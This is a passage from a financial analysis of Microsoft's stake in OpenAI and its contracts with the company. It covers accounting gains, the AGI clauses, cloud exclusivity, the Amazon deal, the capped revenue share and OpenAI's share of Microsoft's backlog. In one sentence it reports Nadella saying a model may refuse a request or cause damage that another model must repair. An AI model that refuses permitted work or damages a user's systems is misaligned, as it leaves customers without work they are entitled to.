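| July–September 2025 | −$3.09 billion | −$0.41 |
| October–December 2025 | +$7.58 billion | +$1.02 |
| January–March 2026 | −$0.01 billion | less than $0.01 |
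| April–June 2026 | +$0.48 billion | +$0.07 |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **+$4.96 billion** | **+$0.67** |
| July–September 2026 | +$0.21 billion | +$0.03 |

The gain of $7.6 billion in October to December 2025, which matches the invented example above only by coincidence, made up a fifth of Microsoft's profit that quarter. In its earnings release, Microsoft (2026) reported that net income rose 60 percent from a year earlier, but only 23 percent without OpenAI.

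The dilution gain on OpenAI brought in no cash. In its cash-flow statement for the quarter, Microsoft subtracted $9.9 billion of gains on investments and derivatives, including this one, from its profit. Microsoft also booked deferred tax on the dilution gain, which is tax it expects to owe later.

Microsoft has not explained in detail why the recapitalization produced such a large gain. One likely cause is that other investors' holdings were converted into ordinary shares. If those investors had previously ranked ahead of Microsoft, the money they had put in would have added little to Microsoft's claim. Once they held ordinary shares, that money would have counted toward every owner's claim in proportion to its stake.

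The $122 billion round has had surprisingly little effect on Microsoft's profit so far. Microsoft's 25 percent stake at the end of June suggests that OpenAI had issued about $58 billion of shares by then. If the new investors ranked equally with Microsoft and OpenAI started with net assets of $20 billion, Microsoft's claim should have grown by about $14 billion. A different starting figure would not change this estimate much.

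OpenAI's losses would have offset part of the gain. OpenAI's recent quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, and Microsoft's 25 percent share of that would be $3.4 billion. Subtracting this share would still leave a gain of more than $10 billion, but Microsoft's pre-tax gain for April to June was only about $0.6 billion. A delay in recording the gain is not a good explanation for the difference, because the gain in the following quarter was even smaller.

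The new investors probably have liquidation preferences, so most of their money would go back to them in a liquidation and add little to Microsoft's claim. This is an inference from the size of the gains, since Microsoft does not describe the order of payment in its note on the investment. If it is correct, Microsoft's dilution gain may only be delayed. Preferred shares usually turn into ordinary shares when a company goes public, so a listing in 2027 could produce another large accounting profit without any change in what Microsoft owns.

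### Gains that news reports called losses

OpenAI added $480 million after tax to Microsoft's profit in April to June 2026. In its July release, Microsoft (2026) reported earnings per share of $4.81 with OpenAI and $4.74 without it, a difference of seven cents. Several news reports mistook this gain for a loss, and some described it as a $600 million write-down.

The $600 million figure is about right as a pre-tax amount, but it was a gain, not a loss. Microsoft's net gain on OpenAI was $5.9 billion for the first nine months of the fiscal year and $6.5 billion for the full year, so it gained $0.6 billion in the last three months. This matches the earnings call, where Hood said that other income for the quarter was $2.8 billion without OpenAI. The total in Microsoft's accounts was about $3.4 billion, which is $0.6 billion more.

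Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) contains a similar mistake. It says that earnings per share would have been seven cents lower if Microsoft had included its OpenAI stake. The earnings figure of $4.81 per share already included the stake, and would have been seven cents lower without it. The article correctly reports a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic.

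The layout of Microsoft's tables probably caused the confusion. Microsoft starts with its reported profit, removes OpenAI's effect and ends with an adjusted profit. When OpenAI has increased the profit, the adjustment is negative and appears in parentheses, so a reader who sees $(0.07) under "Impact from OpenAI" may take it for a loss. If the reported profit is higher than the adjusted one, OpenAI contributed a gain.

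The sign error recurred in October, when a short newswire item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *微软披露：来自OpenAI投资的每股收益影响为负0.03美元* (2026), put OpenAI's effect on July to September earnings at minus $0.03 a share. Microsoft's release for that quarter, *FY27 Q1*, gives earnings per share of $4.92 with OpenAI and $4.89 without it, so the effect was plus $0.03. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) got the sign right, reporting a net gain of $207 million, compared with a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier. Either way, the amount was small next to the $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI that Bishop (2026) reported for the same quarter in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

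A write-down would have been odd in any case. Microsoft writes down a holding of this kind only when the holding's market value appears to have fallen below its value on the books. That book value is at most $12 billion, so OpenAI's valuation would have to drop below about $52 billion, 94 percent less than in March. If the valuation halved, Microsoft would lose nearly $100 billion on paper, but its reported profit would not change.

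## What does Microsoft hold by contract rather than by ownership?

Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's technology, including the model behind ChatGPT, under a license that lasts until a date fixed in the contract. Its shares entitle it to part of OpenAI's value but give it no right to run the models. None of the published license terms depend on the percentage Microsoft owns, so a smaller stake does not reduce its rights under the license.

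Most of what is public about the terms comes from two joint statements, dated October 28, 2025 and April 27, 2026. Both are one-page summaries of much longer agreements. Microsoft (2025) furnished the October statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, along with its quarterly results. Some of the terms confirmed in October were reversed in April, which weakened Microsoft's contractual rights. Microsoft gave up those rights through negotiation, whereas its stake shrank because OpenAI sold shares to other investors.

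### The license to models, products and research

The October agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also expanded them to cover models OpenAI makes after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails," which the statement does not describe. The agreement added one exclusion, for OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's research IP, which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, through 2030, or until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that happens sooner. Research IP doesn't include a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it), or the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, so it can run and adapt OpenAI's released models until the end of 2032.

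Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. If OpenAI released weaker models and kept its best ones in-house, Microsoft's access to the best ones would fall under the shorter research term, and the 2032 date would apply only to the models OpenAI released.

Besides reselling OpenAI's finished models, Microsoft uses its license to develop its own products. Its annual report describes rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure "for integration into our products". On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, Nadella said the company was building on OpenAI's IP to evaluate its products and lower the cost of running them. His two examples from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, were a search feature that retrieves information in several steps and a research tool that adjusts how much reasoning it does to the difficulty of the request, which made the tool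 faster and more accurate. This kind of work would be much harder if Microsoft could only send questions to OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft's license, unlike its shares, expires. Unless the companies renew it, Microsoft will enter 2033 with perhaps a fifth of OpenAI but no right to its new models.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

AGI has been a boundary in the partnership since 2019, when Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of it. OpenAI's nonprofit did not want to sign away in advance a technology that might change the world. OpenAI's progress toward AGI therefore brought Microsoft closer to losing its rights, and OpenAI would be the one to announce that AGI had been reached.

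The October agreement reduced this risk in two ways. An independent expert panel must now verify any declaration OpenAI makes, and a verified declaration would no longer cut Microsoft off from new models, because the license covers them. The joint statement does not explain who picks the experts, what test they apply or how long they may take.

Under the October terms, OpenAI was to declare when it had reached AGI, and the panel was to verify that declaration. Some reports of the later amendment got these roles wrong. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* says the earlier contract required Microsoft to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Quartz (2026) says Microsoft had to assess this.

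AGI still mattered a great deal after October 2025. A verified declaration would have ended four things:

- the exclusivity of Microsoft's license
- Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API
- Microsoft's access to research methods
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to want a strict panel. The April 2026 amendment removed most of this conflict. It ended both kinds of exclusivity and made the revenue share independent of OpenAI's "technology progress".

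Two provisions tied to AGI may well have survived the amendment, although The Next Web concluded that it had removed the AGI clause entirely. The companies' statements don't mention the research rights, which were due to end early if the panel verified AGI, or the computing limits on certain Microsoft models, which apply only until OpenAI declares AGI. If these provisions survived, the panel would still have to verify AGI, though much less money depends on its decision.

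### Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI itself

The October statement says that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that it could not do so before. In interviews the following month, Suleyman said the old restriction was partly a cap on the size of the models Microsoft could train. Such a cap would have kept Microsoft from training a frontier model even if it had the chips, staff and money.

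The one condition on this new freedom is that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI has been reached, the resulting models are "subject to compute thresholds". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the thresholds are presumably maximums. The companies gave no figures, saying only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

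That was in October 2025, and developers have trained larger models since. If the companies have not raised the thresholds, the largest models are now closer to them, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much closer.

The condition applies only to models that draw on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft can build its own frontier model from OpenAI's weights, code or methods, which saves time but makes the model subject to the thresholds. It can also train one without OpenAI's technology, which is slower but lets Microsoft make the model as large as it likes and avoid depending on a license that expires in 2032. The contract therefore gives Microsoft some reason to keep its own work separate from OpenAI's, whatever happens to the stake.

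Microsoft has had contractual permission to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025, five months before the $122 billion round closed. In June 2026, Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, credited a newly rewritten contract with freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. The latest rewrite at that point was the April amendment, but the April statement does not mention Microsoft's own AGI work.

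### Azure's place in OpenAI's business

Microsoft's cloud rights concern two different things: where OpenAI gets its own computing power, and where its customers can buy its products.

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. In January 2025 it exchanged that position for a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning it could choose to provide any additional computing power before OpenAI went to another supplier. OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm that follows the company.

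The October agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. In the same clause, OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, so Microsoft appears to have given up the right in return for the order. The statement sets no deadline for the purchases, so the yearly amount is unknown. The $250 billion is revenue, out of which Microsoft has to pay for data centers, chips and electricity, so it isn't directly comparable with the value of the stake.

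The April statement neither repeated nor withdrew this commitment. In late October 2026, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed it among the ties between the companies.

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could sell API products only through Azure, including those it developed jointly with other companies. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back. A bank, for example, could use the API to build OpenAI's model into its own customer service. US national security customers were an exception and could get the API on whichever cloud they used. OpenAI could offer its other products, such as ChatGPT, on any cloud.

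OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which the companies did not publish. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on any cloud, so each release would have made Azure's exclusivity a little less valuable.

Until the following April, a company that wanted to build on OpenAI's best models had to get them through Azure. This exclusive right probably helped Microsoft's cloud business more than its shares in OpenAI did. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI put that right under strain.

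### Amazon's agreement

Amazon's $50 billion investment came with a commercial deal, announced in February 2026. It had three main parts:

1. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage teams of AI agents. (The name has nothing to do with the general term "frontier model".)
2. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
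3. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for AWS computing.

The two computing commitments did not conflict with the October agreement, since Microsoft had already given up its right of first refusal. OpenAI signed the original AWS contract in November 2025, within weeks of being free to do so.

Frontier was harder to classify. OpenAI could offer non-API products on any cloud, and a platform for managing agents is arguably one. But the agents have to call OpenAI's models constantly to work, and Azure had the exclusive right to sell access to those models. If AWS customers could reach the models through Frontier, Azure's exclusivity would mean little. The October statement doesn't define an API product precisely enough to settle the matter, and the full contract may not have settled it either.

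Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft, but renegotiated with OpenAI instead of going to court. On April 27, two months after Amazon's announcement, the companies amended their contract to let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud, so it no longer mattered what counted as an API product. The Next Web describes the amendment as OpenAI's answer to the conflict between its promises to Amazon and to Microsoft, and the timing supports this.

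The amendment only covers what Microsoft allows OpenAI to do. It does not require OpenAI to use every cloud, so OpenAI can still promise AWS an exclusive role in distributing Frontier.

Microsoft may profit even when OpenAI sells through Amazon's cloud, AWS. An unsigned index.vn summary of another outlet's article says that Microsoft continues to benefit from OpenAI's growth, including sales on AWS. The source is weak, but the claim fits the companies' description of the revenue share, which makes no exception for sales through other clouds. If the share covers all of OpenAI's revenue at the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 for every $100 it earns from an AWS customer.

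### The terms in force in December 2026

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the April amendment in nearly identical words. Microsoft's July annual report lists two extensions of the partnership during the fiscal year, in October 2025 and April 2026. Neither company had announced a further change by early December.

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
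| License to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research methods and internal-only models | through 2030 or until verified AGI, if sooner | no change announced |
| Sale of OpenAI's API | only through Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | through any cloud |
| New OpenAI products | no published rule on timing | first on Azure, with an exception |
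| OpenAI's additional Azure purchases | $250 billion | no change announced |
| Microsoft's right of first refusal on computing | ended | ended |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | until verified AGI | through 2030, up to a maximum total |
| Revenue share paid by Microsoft | continued | ended |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | allowed, with thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP | no change announced |

A non-exclusive license lets Microsoft do the same things with OpenAI's models as before, but Microsoft can no longer stop others from doing them. This hardly matters for Copilot, because Microsoft still has the models and can adapt them. It matters more for Azure, since a customer who wants OpenAI's models can now stay with AWS or Google.

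OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary ...". Read literally, this lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if both conditions hold, so if Microsoft lacked a capability but decided to build it, OpenAI might have to wait. The Next Web's paraphrase replaces "and" with "or", under which Microsoft would lose its priority as soon as it could not support a necessary capability. Both companies published the version with "and", though it is clumsy enough that the contract itself may be phrased differently. Neither company's statement gives the length of Azure's head start, so its value is hard to judge.

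Investors disliked the change at first. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent on the day of the announcement, while shares of Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose slightly, according to The Next Web. At about $399 a share, the average price Microsoft paid in buybacks that month, the fall was worth roughly $90 billion of market value. One day of trading is a noisy measure, and investors did not yet know the size of the new limit on the revenue share.

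### What the limit on the revenue share is worth

Under the revenue share, OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue. In April, the companies said only that the percentage was unchanged. CNBC's source put it at 20 percent, as Quartz reported, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the same figure. The companies' official statements also don't give the cap on total payments, which the technology news site The Information reported as $38 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* and Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* both repeat The Information's figure.

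At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will reach the $38 billion limit once OpenAI has earned $190 billion. If only payments since the amendment count, OpenAI will reach the limit by the end of 2030 only if its revenue averages more than about $41 billion a year over those roughly 4.7 years. If earlier payments also count, it will reach the limit sooner.

Business Chief cites an estimate that the limit could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. OpenAI would still pay $38 billion, so it would have paid $135 billion under the old terms. At 20 percent of revenue, that implies total revenue of $675 billion, or an average of about $144 billion a year, so the estimate assumes very fast growth. If revenue averaged $60 billion a year instead, OpenAI would have paid about $56 billion without the limit, and it would save only $18 billion.

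The estimate also seems to assume that the old payments would have continued through 2030, although a verified declaration of AGI would have stopped them. If revenue averaged $60 billion a year and the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, Microsoft would have received about $20 billion under the October terms. Under the April terms, it would receive the full $38 billion by the middle of 2029. Microsoft gave up the chance of a very large sum in exchange for protection against an early end to the payments. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how soon OpenAI could have persuaded a panel of experts that it had achieved AGI, and in 2026 that no longer seemed a remote possibility.

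Microsoft's stake affects how much it loses when OpenAI pays it less, because the unpaid money stays in a company Microsoft partly owns. With a stake of 23.1 percent, Microsoft would indirectly keep about $22 billion of the $97 billion, leaving a loss of roughly $75 billion before tax. With its old stake of 27 percent, it would have kept about $26 billion. Dilution therefore makes each concession on the contractual payments a little more expensive for Microsoft, although it doesn't reduce the payments themselves.

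In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. As The Next Web points out, neither company has disclosed the size of those payments, so outsiders cannot calculate the amendment's net effect on Microsoft.

OpenAI owes Microsoft the revenue share whether or not it makes a profit, so Microsoft can collect cash even while OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter. Microsoft's shares pay nothing until OpenAI distributes profits or Microsoft sells them. But the revenue share is limited, much like the capped claim Microsoft held before the recapitalization. If OpenAI does extremely well, Microsoft will benefit from the extra growth mostly through its shares.

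### What the shares themselves confer

The stake gives Microsoft very little say over who runs OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC and remove any of them. It would have this power even if its own stake were much smaller than Microsoft's. Microsoft has no seat on the board and has not had an observer there since July 2024.

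The October and April statements call Microsoft an investor and "a major shareholder" and list no veto or special vote. Shareholders of a Delaware company normally vote on mergers and some charter changes, so Microsoft's shares may give it some influence over those decisions. Microsoft effectively had the right to approve major transactions under the old structure, but it is unclear whether it still does.

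OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization, and the October statement begins with Microsoft's support for it, then sets out the new terms. Microsoft very likely used its consent to obtain the longer license, the expert panel and the freedom to pursue AGI. If so, its stake helped it win contractual rights that no longer depend on the stake. In April 2026 its bargaining strength came instead from its exclusivity, which OpenAI needed it to give up.

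Microsoft also accounts for OpenAI as a company it influences but does not control. A company must include another business fully in its accounts if it has the power to direct that business's most important activities and a large enough interest in the results. Microsoft instead uses the equity method for OpenAI.

If later share sales reduced Microsoft's stake to less than 20 percent, accountants would no longer presume that Microsoft has significant influence over OpenAI, which the equity method requires. They would have to look for other evidence of influence, such as large transactions between the companies or one company's dependence on the other's technology, and the contracts would provide ample evidence of both. Microsoft discloses its revenue from OpenAI because the equity method makes OpenAI a related party, so it might disclose less if the accounting method changed.

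The Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar conclusion under British competition law in March 2025, when it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. It therefore could not investigate the partnership as a merger. In its view, Microsoft had acquired its influence in 2019, and only a later increase to control would have counted as a new merger. It did not decide whether the partnership was good or bad for competition.

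The British regulator generally presumes material influence when an investor has more than 25 percent of the votes. It may examine holdings as small as 15 percent, and it also considers commercial agreements. Microsoft had few votes in OpenAI, so its influence had rested largely on money and computing power. The regulator's 2025 decision came before the recapitalization and before the contract was rewritten twice. Since then OpenAI has gained the right to buy computing power from anyone and to sell all its products on any cloud, so Microsoft probably has less influence now than the regulator found.

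## How much does Microsoft depend on OpenAI?

Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a supplier of AI models and as a cloud customer. Its reliance on OpenAI's models probably fell a little in 2026, as it put more models from other developers, especially Anthropic, into its products. But it came to rely more on OpenAI's spending, which rose from 7 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June to about 11 percent in the following quarter. Losing OpenAI as a customer would now probably hurt Microsoft more than a dispute over models, because Microsoft's license lets it keep running OpenAI's models through 2032.

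### The models in Microsoft's products

Microsoft sells AI in three main forms. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, and it had more than 30 million paid subscriptions by July 2026. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. Foundry, part of Azure, lets companies build their own software on models from many developers.

At the start of the year OpenAI was clearly a central supplier. On its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) named running OpenAI's models for its Copilots as one of its highest-volume workloads. By the July call, Microsoft was putting much more emphasis on choice. The two calls together give this picture:

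| Product | Models available in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude in the Researcher agent, and Microsoft's own MAI models for some common tasks |
| GitHub Copilot | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and an MAI coding model |
| Foundry | more than 11,000 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft |

Nadella did not say how much of the work each developer's models do, so it is hard to tell how far the others have replaced OpenAI's. The best clue is the number of Foundry customers who use models from more than one developer. In January, more than 1,500 customers had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Between the start of the year and July, the number building with models from several developers grew fivefold. If the two counts measure roughly the same thing, about 7,500 of Foundry's 100,000 customers were using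 several developers' models by July. Most customers would then still use a single developer's models, and for many that is presumably OpenAI, whose models Azure has sold the longest.

Microsoft has also changed how it builds its products. In the July call, Nadella described keeping the model separate from the "harness", the surrounding software that stores a user's context and earlier steps and connects the model to other programs. This separation lets Microsoft replace one model with another without rebuilding the product. Nadella said "every model is substitutable" and that Microsoft's Copilots already work this way. He argued for this approach partly on grounds of reliability, because a model may refuse a request and a company may need a second model to repair damage that the first one caused.

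The claim is easier to believe for routine work than for the hardest tasks. Nadella said an MAI model in Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a much lower cost. For GitHub Copilot, he said developers using the MAI coding model still had access to "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic". Microsoft still needs an outside supplier for its most demanding work, but it can apparently choose between two, which is better than having only one.

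Microsoft's license protects its access to OpenAI's released models, but Microsoft isn't known to have a similar right to Anthropic's Claude. If OpenAI's models fell behind Anthropic's, Microsoft would rely more on the company with which it has the weaker contract.

### Microsoft's investment in Anthropic

Microsoft's relationship with Anthropic is a smaller version of its relationship with OpenAI. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Anthropic is therefore a supplier, a customer and an investment for Microsoft, and it also competes with Microsoft for business users.

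Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in April to June 2026. After tax of about 20 percent, the gain added roughly 34 cents a share, almost five times what the much larger OpenAI stake added that quarter. The difference arises because Microsoft does not use the equity method for Anthropic. The gain probably reflects a price that other investors had paid for similar shares while Anthropic was still private.

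Anthropic's shares have had a daily market price since the company went public in November. Microsoft will probably have to record changes in that price every quarter, which could make the Anthropic investment more visible in Microsoft's profits than the OpenAI stake.

Microsoft's ties to Anthropic give it some protection against problems specific to OpenAI, such as a contract dispute or a disappointing new model. They give it much less protection against a general fall in demand for AI, which could reduce Microsoft's sales to both companies and the value of both investments at the same time.

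### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's $331.8 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026. That figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on June 30.

OpenAI's debt to Microsoft may be ordinary, since large business customers often take two or three months to pay. The debt equals three months of OpenAI's average payments during the year, and probably less than three months of recent bills, because the payments were growing. Debt growing much faster than Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI would be a warning sign.

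From July to September, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the previous fiscal year. Bishop points out that this was more than Microsoft brought in from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses for PCs and Surface devices.

Most of the money presumably pays for computing. OpenAI rents AI chips to train and run its models. Nadella said in July that OpenAI also uses servers with Microsoft's own Cobalt processors, which handle general computing, and that ChatGPT uses a Microsoft service called Web IQ to get information from the web.

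Microsoft's cloud business is much less concentrated. Its revenue passed $214 billion in fiscal 2026, and Hood said nearly 90 percent came from customers other than frontier model companies. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 11 percent of the total, which fits Hood's figure and suggests that Anthropic and other frontier developers were still paying Microsoft little by comparison. Azure, the part of the cloud business that rents out computing, is more exposed. Its revenue was just over $100 billion, so OpenAI could have supplied up to a quarter of it. The fraction is lower if Microsoft books the revenue share elsewhere.

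These figures don't show how much profit Microsoft makes on OpenAI. The revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, while computing is expensive to provide. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, called the split of revenue between the two a key open question. 杨 (Yang) reports in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Ader would think better of the business if more of the revenue came from services, because that would show Microsoft was selling something OpenAI needed.

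Ader's view makes more sense for judging how long the income will last, because the revenue share is capped and has an end date. The opposite preference could be justified, at least in the short run. If $5 billion of the $24.1 billion were revenue share, that part could earn Microsoft as much profit as the other $19 billion.

### OpenAI's part of the backlog

OpenAI accounts for a far larger share of Microsoft's backlog than of its current revenue. The backlog, which Microsoft reports as "commercial remaining performance obligation", is business that customers have signed for but Microsoft has not yet booked as revenue. OpenAI's share of it shows how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI's future spending.

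Microsoft's backlog stood at $392 billion in September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. It rose to $625 billion over the next three months, mostly because of OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order. In January 2026, Microsoft CFO Amy Hood said OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the total, or roughly $281 billion.

The total hardly changed in the next quarter, when Microsoft (2026) reported $627 billion. It rose to $678 billion in June. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives the latest figure, $677 billion in September.

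Hood did not give a new percentage for OpenAI in July, but her remarks allow an estimate. She said the backlog had grown 84 percent in a year, and 25 percent without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, the rest of the backlog would have grown to $460 billion by June 2026, leaving $218 billion, or 32 percent of the total, for OpenAI. This is a minimum, because OpenAI already had some Azure contracts in June 2025.

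The January figures help to fill the gap. They imply that OpenAI's part of the backlog was about $29 billion at the end of 2024. If it was still about that size in June 2025, the calculation for June 2026 is:

Rest of the backlog: ($368 billion − $29 billion) × 1.25 = $424 billion

OpenAI's part: $678 billion − $424 billion = $254 billion, or 37 percent

OpenAI's share has probably fallen from 45 percent to between 32 and 41 percent. A share above 41 percent is unlikely because the amount from OpenAI would have to be larger than it was in December, and Hood said all of the growth between March and June came from customers other than frontier model companies. This estimate doesn't necessarily apply to September, because Microsoft signed another large Azure commitment that quarter with a customer that AlphaSense's summary does not name.

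This decline offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI supplied at least $218 billion of the backlog's $310 billion growth over the whole fiscal year, or 70 percent. Its share of the backlog fell afterwards because other customers signed new contracts while OpenAI used up part of its existing one.

At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would also take more than six years to use the $254 billion of services it has ordered, and longer if part of the $10 billion is revenue share, which does not count toward the order. Either the contracts run well into the 2030s or Microsoft expects OpenAI to spend much more each quarter than it does now.

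### The 70 percent estimate

In August 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI supplies around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Bloomberg made the estimate, and 杨's article explains the calculation. Microsoft had just published the $24.1 billion figure, so the only other number Bloomberg needed was Microsoft's total AI revenue.

Microsoft has published such a total only twice, and never for a full fiscal year. The more recent figure was an annual run rate of $37 billion for the quarter that ended in March 2026, which Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) also reports. A run rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year, so this one means about $9.3 billion for the quarter. Microsoft said the run rate had grown 123 percent in a year, and Bloomberg used that growth rate to estimate full-year fiscal revenue at about $34 billion.

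Steady growth of 123 percent a year is about 22 percent a quarter, which leads to the same total:

| Quarter | Estimated AI revenue |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $6.2 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $7.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $9.3 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.3 billion |
| **Fiscal 2026** | **about $34 billion** |

Dividing $24.1 billion by $34 billion gives 71 percent. Bloomberg stated its conclusion cautiously, as more than half and probably about 70 percent.

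For OpenAI's part to be as low as half, Microsoft's AI business would have had to earn $48 billion in the year, well above even the March run rate. The growth assumption is therefore a smaller problem than the possibility that the two figures don't cover the same things. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the $24.1 billion includes all sales to OpenAI as well as the revenue share, but some of those sales, such as general-purpose servers, may not count toward Microsoft's AI total. If $5 billion of the $24.1 billion lies outside that total, OpenAI's part drops to about 56 percent.

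The estimate also covers OpenAI only as a customer. The other 30 percent includes Copilot subscriptions and sales of OpenAI's models to other companies through Azure, and much of that revenue still relies on OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI stopped producing good models, Microsoft could lose some of this revenue too, unless it switched to Claude or its own models in time.

Microsoft would not necessarily lose the whole 70 percent if OpenAI left. Hood said in July that demand for Azure still exceeded the available capacity, so Microsoft could rent at least some of OpenAI's chips to someone else. Corden's (2026) headline, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, therefore claims more than the numbers support. They show where the revenue came from in one year but give little indication of how much of it Microsoft could replace.

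### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one recent quarter, so it still needs investors' money to meet its commitments, which include $388 billion in orders with Azure and AWS.

At that rate of loss, the $122 billion round would last about nine quarters. This is a rough estimate, because operating losses usually include some non-cash costs, such as shares for employees, and OpenAI's revenue and spending are both changing quickly. The $11 billion that OpenAI had secured in a later funding round by the start of December would not cover one quarter's loss at that rate.

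The $122 billion round reduced Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI, but it also supplied money that OpenAI can use to pay its Azure bills, and Microsoft put in little or nothing. The round was about five times what OpenAI paid Microsoft in fiscal 2026. If Microsoft had blocked new investment to protect its stake, assuming it still could, it would have put its own revenue at risk.

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said on the January call that investors were worried about the durability of the 45 percent of the backlog that came from OpenAI. Hood replied that she would have thought about the question "quite differently". The other 55 percent, roughly $350 billion, came from many products, industries and countries. It had grown 28 percent in a year, and she said it was larger and more diversified than most competitors' entire backlogs. She called the OpenAI relationship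 "a great partnership" and said Microsoft continued to be OpenAI's provider of scale.

Her point about size is fair. By June 2026 the backlog without OpenAI was probably larger than the whole backlog had been a year earlier. But the 55 percent was a little less diverse than she made it sound, because it included Anthropic's Azure commitment. If Microsoft booked the full $30 billion in that quarter, the non-OpenAI backlog would have grown by about 17 percent without it, instead of 28. She also did not answer Thill's question about whether OpenAI would be able to pay.

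Hood gave a more useful answer when another analyst on the same call asked whether Microsoft could earn back the cost of its AI chips. She said contracts with some of Microsoft's largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life, and that much of the capacity it was buying was already sold for most of that time. Selling capacity in advance removes the risk that Microsoft buys chips it has no customers for, but customers could still fail to pay, and that risk may be concentrated in a few very large contracts.

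If OpenAI failed to pay, Microsoft's direct loss would be the unpaid bills, which were $6.0 billion in June. The larger loss would come from chips and data centers that Microsoft had built for OpenAI and could not rent to others at a similar price. Microsoft would not have to write off the $254 billion backlog, because backlog isn't an asset on its balance sheet.

In July Hood gave reasons to think Microsoft could limit this cost. About two-thirds of its capital spending goes to chips and other short-lived equipment, and it can slow these purchases if demand weakens. It can also use spare capacity for its own products. In January she had said that Microsoft allocates new chips first to its Copilots and its researchers, and that Azure customers get the rest.

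These measures would work well if OpenAI alone got into trouble while demand for AI stayed strong, but less well in a general downturn, when OpenAI would also find it hardest to raise money. Nadella seems to have this possibility in mind. He told analysts in July that "all of us" were reading about 1873, when a boom in American railroad building ended in a financial panic.

### The warnings in the annual report

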